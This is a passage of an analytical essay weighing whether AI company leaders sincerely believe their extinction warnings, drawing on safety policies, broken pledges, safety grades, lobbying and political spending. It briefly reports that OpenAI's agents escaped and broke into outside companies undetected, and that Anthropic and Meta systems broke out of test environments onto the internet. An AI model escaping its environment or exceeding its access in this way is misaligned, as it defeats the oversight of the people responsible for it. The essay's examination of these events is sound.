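This reply depends on near-certainty, which is its weakness. If a careful company could lower the risk of extinction even from 95% to 94%, it would save 80 million lives on average, and quitting would not obviously be right. Someone less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares has to ask how much good a public refusal might do. Take the invented figures used earlier, in which a careful company lowers the risk from 20% to 17%. Suppose that a worldwide halt would lower it to 2%, and that no halt will happen while the company keeps building. If stopping creates a probability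 *h* of a halt, the risk becomes 20 − 18*h* percent, so stopping is safer than building when *h* is more than one in six. If the company could lower the risk only to 19%, stopping would be safer when *h* is more than one in eighteen.

Nobody knows how likely a halt would become if a leading company stopped. Its chief executive would lose his inside knowledge and much of his bargaining power with governments. But he could argue for a halt without anyone replying that he was building AI himself.

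## Have the companies that promise caution made AI development safer?

If a company defends building AI on the grounds that it is more careful than its rivals, its record should show that it is. Amodei makes the most developed case of this kind. In his November essay, he argues that a responsible company can improve its competitors in several ways. Recruits put pressure on those competitors, and customers and journalists sometimes do too. In his view, the company also helps by publishing safety techniques that others can copy and detailed analyses of the risks that help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei compares this race to the top to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

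He insists that it doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But Jacob Coxon described Anthropic in similar terms when he resigned in September. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly.

Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field, and that the race to the top works to some extent from behind. But after the White House accord in September, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the remark in a list of nine complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list along with Amodei's reply, in which he agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remark better. If a company can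 do most of the good from second place, it has little excuse for the extra speed that comes from being first.

### Did the others follow?

The practice most likely to have spread from Anthropic is publishing a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Meta and xAI have since published their own.

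Amodei's theory predicts this, but government pressure could also explain it. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to produce frameworks. Some governments have since made them compulsory. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, noted that five American companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

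Amodei also says that Anthropic played a key part in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, at a time when regulation was unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version. If so, Anthropic may have influenced its rivals through legislation as well as the job market. But his evidence for the job-market effect is hard to check, because he doesn't say which practices the recruits mentioned or which companies changed.

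### Holding models back

Companies have also restricted models that they could have sold. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. The Future of Life Institute says Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. Anthropic held the model back and in June released a successor, Fable 5, with more safeguards. Amodei lists the delay, along with Anthropic's strict filters against biological weapons, among the safety choices that cost the company a lot of money.

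Keeping a tool like that from criminals surely made people safer for a while. Mowshowitz accepts that such choices were expensive, though he thinks that in several cases circumstances the public couldn't see forced Anthropic to make them. But holding back a model protects less against loss of control than against misuse, because the company may still use the model internally, perhaps to develop its successor. In June Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and by October, according to Calvin, Claude was leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended that framework as necessary for flexibility.

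OpenAI went further in July and paused its training after its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The pause shows that a leading company can stop training alone, at least briefly, and remain a leader.

OpenAI's decision to stop is weaker evidence that promises of caution work. OpenAI stopped because of an accident, not because a test had crossed a threshold in its framework, and nothing suggests that it was following Anthropic's example. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's developers did not detect the escape as it happened. Systems at Anthropic and Meta have also broken out of their test environments and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as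 evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Amodei concedes that this was another mistake.

Embedded evaluators, the outside experts who now work inside Anthropic, may prove a better example of the race to the top. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for anyone else, and within three weeks its main rivals had signed the White House accord, which recommended similar steps. But the accord was voluntary, and the government had its own reasons for wanting it. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

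Most of what the public knows about these companies comes from the companies themselves, a weakness that outside evaluators also address. But the evaluators can't stop a release just because they find it dangerous.

### The promise to pause alone

The original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to more than testing. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, summarised its main pledge: if Anthropic believed its tools had advanced beyond its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". The policy sorted models into safety levels, each of which required certain safeguards before the company went further. Its purpose was to bind Anthropic to the promise before the company knew what it would have to give up to keep it.

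In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the changes. Anthropic now asks itself for a "strong argument" that it has dealt with each risk, instead of using fixed safety levels. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the dangers its models pose. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every company should have to do. Anthropic has dropped its promise to hold back a potentially unsafe model regardless of what its rivals do.

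Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". What it promises now depends on the competition:

| Anthropic's position | What it undertakes |
|---|---|
| Well ahead of its rivals | To make the strong argument for safety |
| Facing rivals with strong safeguards | To match them or do better |
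| Facing close rivals with weaker safeguards | Nothing specific |

Mowshowitz thinks the last of these situations is the most likely. It is also where a promise to be careful would cost the most.

Anthropic has in effect written "someone else would build it anyway" into its safety policy. It may now proceed with a dangerous model because the model adds little to the danger that rivals are already creating. If that reasoning plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust was set up to protect the company's mission and can appoint four of the seven directors. But Anthropic's seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, as legal experts pointed out in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

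Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic judges its own arguments. He says a company that badly wants to release a model can always find a case that convinces itself, and the fixed levels were meant to prevent this. He also notes that Anthropic no longer promises to keep itself physically able to pause, so it might be unprepared to pause even if it wanted to. Peter Wildeford argued that if Anthropic didn't at least follow the rules it recommends for everyone, the experiment in voluntary self-government would have largely failed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business, and that its policies had always focused too little on the harm AI was already doing.

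There are reasonable arguments for the change. If the earlier estimate is right that a lone American company's exit would hardly delay AI, a long solo pause might achieve little, and Anthropic would lose its influence. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also argues that risk reports will be more honest if nobody has to fear that a frank one will automatically block a release. In October, Amodei defended the rewrite, saying it gave the company flexibility it needed.

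But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause alone matters only if others might carry on, so the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning the promise was equally a reason not to make it. Perhaps the company hadn't thought this through. Perhaps it expected its rivals or the government to adopt similar limits before the promise put it at a disadvantage, and they didn't. On that reading, the race to the top failed to spread its most important practice. OpenAI had already, in April 2025, reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause alone, some of them citing competitors.

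### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. This was a much firmer commitment than a statement of concern, because computing power is what AI researchers need most and what a company would most like to use for products.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never come close to giving the team a fifth of the company's computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

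It is hard to see how OpenAI could still be keeping a promise to a team that no longer exists, even though the promise left it some room. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, which became a small share of its total as it bought more, and the company never explained how it would count it. The four years would also run until mid-2027. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Amodei wants rivals to hear why recruits like him leave. Leike's reasons were already public, but OpenAI did not revive the team.

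### Why a broken promise says more than building does

An executive who warns of extinction can still explain why he builds AI, because he never said that he wouldn't. A broken promise is much harder to explain. If a company promises a team a fifth of its computing power, the fact that other companies didn't do the same is no excuse for failing to deliver it. If the company could have kept its promise and chose not to, its conduct contradicts a specific commitment as well as the general tone of its warnings.

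Even so, a broken promise doesn't prove that the promise was a lie. People sincerely promise to give up smoking and then fail. To show insincerity, a critic would need evidence about what was happening when the company made the promise, for example that nobody at OpenAI had ever planned where the computing power would come from. A broken promise also casts doubt directly on the sincerity of the promise but only indirectly on the sincerity of the warning, because an executive who lied about a budget might still believe that AI could kill everyone.

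Abandoning a commitment does more damage to a company's claim to be the careful builder, because that claim is a prediction that the company will hold back when doing so is expensive. The public then has a reason to doubt the company's next such commitment.

Anthropic withdrew its promise in a published document and gave a reason, whereas OpenAI reportedly didn't keep its promise. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it, but it doesn't help people who had relied on it, and Mowshowitz says many had done so when making important decisions.

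Anthropic's statements since it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February are harder to excuse. When Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives in September, the company defended itself partly by pointing to the policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That description is generous to the February version. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". NPR quotes him adding that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this restores the promise to pause even if rivals don't, since a company can't take as long as necessary and also keep up with rivals who don't. But Amodei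 named no test that Anthropic could fail, and the company itself decides when it is confident.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before that speech, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction warning that Amodei signed, published an attack on Anthropic called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

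*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories to the statement within a week. They include Nate Soares, who wants a halt, Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and R. Jay Wallace, the philosopher whose account of hypocrisy came up earlier. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center backed the statement with three charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

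That month, an Anthropic spokesperson told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that the company had sought to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The spokesperson's reply restated the theory without addressing the charges.

The charges vary in strength. Anthropic published its February rewrite, and TIME covered it as the company dropping its flagship safety pledge, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The lobbying record is mixed. Anthropic backed SB 53, but a draft bill it shared with Congress this autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law. After heavy criticism, Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm they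 cause. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points. The Center's strongest charge concerns the promise to pause alone, because nobody disputes that Anthropic gave it up.

Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. By that test, Anthropic's lobbying matters as much as its laboratory practices.

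Calling Anthropic "not safe" also doesn't mean it is less safe than its rivals, since it could be the most careful company in the industry and still be far from careful enough. Some critics go further than the statement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even of the most careful company if it were also the furthest ahead, because it would reach the dangerous systems first.

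### The grades

The Future of Life Institute has tried to compare the companies directly. For its summer 2026 index, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew about, using absolute standards and choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the areas.

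| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

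"Existential safety" covers how well a company is preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six areas, but in this one it got only a D+, the same grade as OpenAI. The grades support both Amodei's claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and the Center's claim that Anthropic is not safe.

The grades give less support to the idea that Anthropic leads the other companies to improve. Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded the previous winter, four did worse in the summer, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Changes in the grading may explain some of the decline, since the institute added two indicators on current harms, one of them about military work, and a new member joined the panel. But there is no sign that the other companies are catching up.

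The institute campaigns to restrict AI development, so it isn't a neutral examiner. It organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Endorsing the 2025 statement is one of the 37 indicators, and answering the institute's own questionnaire is another. Three of its officers and one of its seven graders, David Krueger, signed the statement against Anthropic. This probably makes the low marks a little less reliable and Anthropic's first place more reliable, since people who campaign against what the company is doing still ranked it first. Companies also earn marks for publishing information. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure.

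### What nobody can measure

The grades and the list of kept and broken promises cannot show whether these companies lowered the total risk. That depends on the difference between the risk with a company and the risk without it (q and p in the earlier example), and nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic was never founded. In that world, OpenAI might have published a safety framework later or not at all, but it might also have been under less pressure to release its models quickly. The staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic might have done the same safety research at a university with much weaker models, or stayed at OpenAI and made it more cautious.

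The effects on speed and safety are also hard to compare. It is possible to date roughly when a rival matched a new model, but much harder to estimate how many months of safety research a published technique is worth. A method that makes today's chatbots behave well may not work at all on a system smarter than its makers, or it may be the first step toward a method that does.

Even many years without a catastrophe would be little evidence that a careful company had reduced the risk. In the invented example, the company lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to 17%. Survival would then be 83% likely with the company and 80% likely without it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, where 1 would be no evidence at all.

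## Do extinction warnings serve the companies that make them?

Anyone who calls these warnings insincere has to explain why an executive would warn people about his own product without believing the warning. The usual explanation is that warnings are good for business.

### The share sale

Anthropic has had the most to gain lately. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors were buying 980 million of its shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The underwriters then bought another 147 million under an option, which brought the final total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought a further $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. Existing shareholders sold less than $2 billion, so almost all of the money went to the company, but everyone who kept their shares now owns stock with a public price. *Anthropic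 IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. Three days later it published a post saying that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Fortune (2026) reported that the timing made some observers wonder whether the company was stirring up hype. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, called the proposal "an incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO" (*Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal*, 2026).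 He thought the company wanted to rush ahead while blaming the "least cautious actors" for forcing it to.

Marcus is right that Anthropic gave up very little by making the proposal. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*, a spokesperson explained that the company was calling for leading competitors to have systems that would allow a pause, not for a pause itself. A company with no intention of slowing down could have published the same post. The timing is weaker evidence, because Amodei had also warned of civilisation-level damage in January, and a company that issues warnings every few months will issue one close to almost any date.

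### Warnings as advertisements

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, gives the best version of the hype argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues, roughly, that AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative. The investment pays off only if people use the technology in every part of their work and private lives, and they will do that only if they think it is extraordinarily capable. Nothing sounds more capable than a machine that could end civilisation, and such a machine, he says, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

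Anthropic might also profit from seeming careful. If customers believe that AI is dangerous, they have a reason to buy it from the company that worries about it most, much as talk of car crashes helps a manufacturer known for safe cars. Fortune reports that critics have accused Anthropic of using its safety rhetoric to set itself apart from competitors.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the public has let the industry set the terms of the debate, partly because journalists and politicians have few ways to criticise what technologists tell them. When Jacob Coxon and a colleague at Anthropic gave their warnings in September, most people assumed that those who make the technology must know best. Ball cites Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage. On this account, a frightening prediction flatters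 the person who makes it, because it implies that only a genius could build something so dangerous. Ball thinks the tech companies have told this story so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

Some warnings clearly advertise a product. When Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find security flaws in every major operating system, every bank's head of security learned what the model could do. The claim that some future system might kill everyone is much weaker evidence that today's chatbot is worth paying for. It is better suited to attracting investors, who are buying a share of whatever the company builds ten years from now.

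### Rules that small rivals can't afford

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied an economists' story about Prohibition to AI in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In the story, Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. Andreessen argued that the AI debate had its own Baptists, who sincerely feared the technology, and its own bootleggers, chief executives who would profit if the government licensed a few large companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He added that the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which were meant to tame the biggest banks but left them bigger.

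Rules can do this because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend half of it on them. Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would cover the same cost with about 80 minutes of revenue.

Critics made this argument about the June proposal too. Kylan Gibbs, who runs the AI company Inworld and used to work at Google DeepMind, said that if Anthropic convinced governments that AI was dangerous, officials might trust the company to help write the rules, which might then restrict open-source rivals. The economist Luis Garicano suspected that frontier companies feared open weights because free models threaten their profits. The Johns Hopkins professor Francesco Bianchi found it convenient that a market leader wanted to freeze the status quo.

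Bianchi's point is only partly right, because a cap on capability alone would hurt the leader. Rivals would reach the cap while the leader waited there, and customers would buy whichever model was cheapest. To keep its lead, a company needs rules that hold its followers back, such as limits on the chips they can buy or a ban on publishing weights. Amodei asked for continued limits on China's access to chips in his September essay. Of his requests, this one most obviously benefits Anthropic, though he has given a reason for it that doesn't depend on profit.

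Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he says, but that the same cannot be said of Altman or Musk. He also thinks Amodei's sincerity makes little difference. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that every part of Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". His example is the plan for outside evaluators with desks inside each company. Banks have had such supervisors for years, but only because the government requires them. Karpf asks who would pay the AI evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they depend on the people they check. If they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

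Karpf's worry about pay is reasonable. His claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is weaker now that Amodei says the law should require these evaluators. It is also hard to see how an agreement with China to slow down would favour Anthropic in particular.

### Taking attention from present harms

Two days after Amodei's call for pacing, The Intercept published Natasha Lennard's column *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe, but argues that, whatever it is, warning of catastrophe is "a highly convenient way" for them to avoid dealing with the damage that AI is already doing. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. People worried about extinction may have less energy left for harms such as river pollution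 and military targeting systems.

Philosophers have examined this argument more carefully than the others. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from press coverage as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they push for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that anything with those effects distracts people from the harm AI does now.

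Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both that growth and the rise in worry. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone feared AI, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Politicians also kept dealing with current problems. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that attention is not fixed, and that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased. They do allow for some distraction, since a regulator worried about extinction might give less priority to removing bias from training data.

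One of the paper's seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and its evidence stops in 2024. Autumn 2026 offers a rough later test. If the September warnings had distracted the public from everyday complaints about AI, those complaints should have faded. Instead, Sledge (2026) reported at the end of October in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, also published in The Intercept, that a bipartisan backlash had forced the industry's political groups to change tactics.

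### Who warns and who doesn't

If extinction warnings helped to sell AI, the executives with the most to sell should give the most warnings. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in December 2024 in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete, by collecting statements from the heads of the largest technology companies. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, each worth more than a trillion dollars.

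Lovely found that, among the current company heads he looked at, only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. The others mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, said that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Two years earlier, according to a book Lovely cites, Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

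This is strong evidence against the idea that Big Tech as a whole invented the extinction story. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses are different. Microsoft sells office software and Amazon rents out computers, and neither needs its customers to believe in superintelligence. A young company that loses money and hopes to build something more powerful than any existing technology has more to gain from a story about how powerful AI could become. A defender of the hype explanation can therefore argue that the warnings serve only the frontier start-ups.

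Lovely also replies that the CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic sounded less worried as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. A month later Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks they were responding to investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation, although he allows that their views may have changed. If he is right about the pressure, the warnings became bad for business as the companies grew.

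In 2026 both men returned to warning as Anthropic prepared its share sale and OpenAI considered one. This timing fits the hype explanation better than the evidence Lovely had when he wrote. But in the same year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and AI began to speed up AI research, so someone sincerely worried would also have warned more.

### What the companies ask governments for

If executives warn of extinction to get rules that keep out competitors, they should welcome such rules when legislators offer them, but OpenAI did not. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hardly any start-up could have met that threshold, so the bill was close to what a company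 seeking a monopoly should want. Lovely records that OpenAI, Google and Meta all campaigned against the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

OpenAI's record fits a different cynical explanation, which Lovely also mentions. A company may talk about distant catastrophes to seem responsible and to put off regulation indefinitely.

The companies' spending on lobbying in Washington has risen quickly. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives these figures for the first half of 2026:

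| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Compared with earlier spending |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | About the same |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | About the same |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

The Financial Times said the companies were trying to limit regulation and influence the rules on data centres and advanced models. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that spending jumped again in the third quarter, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) put Meta's spending alone at $5.9 million for that quarter. Google's laboratory chief signed the extinction statement, while bosses at Microsoft and Meta dismiss the danger. All three companies lobby on a similar scale, so a company evidently doesn't need to frighten legislators to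 get their attention.

Lobbying totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Election spending is more informative because the two main networks of AI super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, have fought each other. Leading the Future wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Its backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who joined Altman in November in calling for limits on AI. On the other side, Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

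The two networks' most expensive clash was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. They spent $50.7 million in the party primaries, including $21.3 million on his race, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign filings, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June. He said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future held back from most competitive races in the autumn, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported were defeated.

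These records make it hard to attribute a single strategy to the industry. Money from OpenAI's leadership and investors went to defeat Bores, who had tried to regulate the danger OpenAI warns about, while Anthropic's money supported him. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim to want regulation. The spending is weaker evidence about Anthropic's sincerity, because a company would have had reason to support Bores whether it believed its own warnings or wanted regulation to hold back its competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company gains from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

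The content of the rules is better evidence about regulatory capture than the donations are. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic backed, places its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller rivals are exempt from them. The evidence on state safety rules is therefore mostly against the capture theory. The evidence on chip exports is much less clear, because the controls that Amodei defends on security grounds also handicap the Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices.

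### Have the warnings moved anyone?

The hype explanation also assumes that warnings make investors and customers want more AI, but there is little evidence for this. Lennard, who is suspicious of the executives' motives, notes that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings. Markets fall for many reasons, but a fall would be surprising if the warnings were effective advertising.

Anthropic's own shares sold easily two months later, closing their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic’s prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). This shows that investors would tolerate the warnings, but not that the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's revenue had grown enormously, which would explain the demand even if the warnings had no effect. The two sceptical investors Krudy quoted were worried about the high price, the strength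 of Anthropic's defences against competitors and whether it was wise to buy so early, and neither mentioned extinction as a risk or as a selling point.

Anthropic led with hope when it addressed investors. In the video for its investor roadshow, Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles" if AI goes well, and added that the company must manage the risks (quoted in Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The prospectus did mention existential risk, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played the danger down quite a lot. A company that believed fear would raise its share price could have emphasized the danger in both the video and the prospectus.

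Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and helping with eulogies. This is consistent with his argument, because he thinks frightening talk achieves something the commercials can't. But he offers no survey or sales figures to support that claim.

Legislators are the one audience that has clearly responded, and their response has been unfavorable to the companies. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence because "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks demanded greater scrutiny before they became tied up with the public markets. Sacks wanted the share sale halted while someone investigated Coxon's claims.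 In November California sued OpenAI for, in Sanders's words, "knowingly building artificial intelligence models without safeguards". Years of public warnings will not help the company argue that it didn't know about the risks.

### A benefit is not a motive

Even if the warnings help the companies on balance, it doesn't follow that the companies issue them for that reason. A surgeon who is paid for each operation benefits whenever he recommends one, but some of his patients do need surgery. One could test whether the fee affects his advice by checking whether surgeons on a fixed salary recommend the operation less often.

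Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, also warns of extinction, though he never joined a big technology company. Ball calls the idea that AI could cause extinction a story imposed by the industry, but he traces it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Altman also wrote his bleakest post before he had an AI company to promote.

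The AI industry could have ended up with leaders who sincerely hold views that help them raise money, without anyone having planned it. People who were convinced early on that AI would be immensely powerful were the most likely to start companies to build it, and investors were likely to back the founders who seemed most convinced.

Serazio quotes Coxon's insistence that the fear of extinction "is not a marketing stunt" and replies that a warning "can be *both* alarmist and advertising". He says the doomsday talk is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". If he is right, there is good reason to distrust executives' choice of words and timing, and to read their policy proposals closely. But his argument can't show that they are insincere, because it applies equally well to executives who mean what they say.

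## What evidence is there of what the executives believe?

A warning that benefits the speaker can still be honest, so the charge of insincerity needs evidence of what the executives believe. People are insincere when they assert something they don't believe. An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and tells an interviewer 25% is insincere about the figure, but he is exaggerating a danger he believes is real. An executive who has talked himself into thinking that humanity needs his company may be deceiving himself, but he isn't lying when he says it does.

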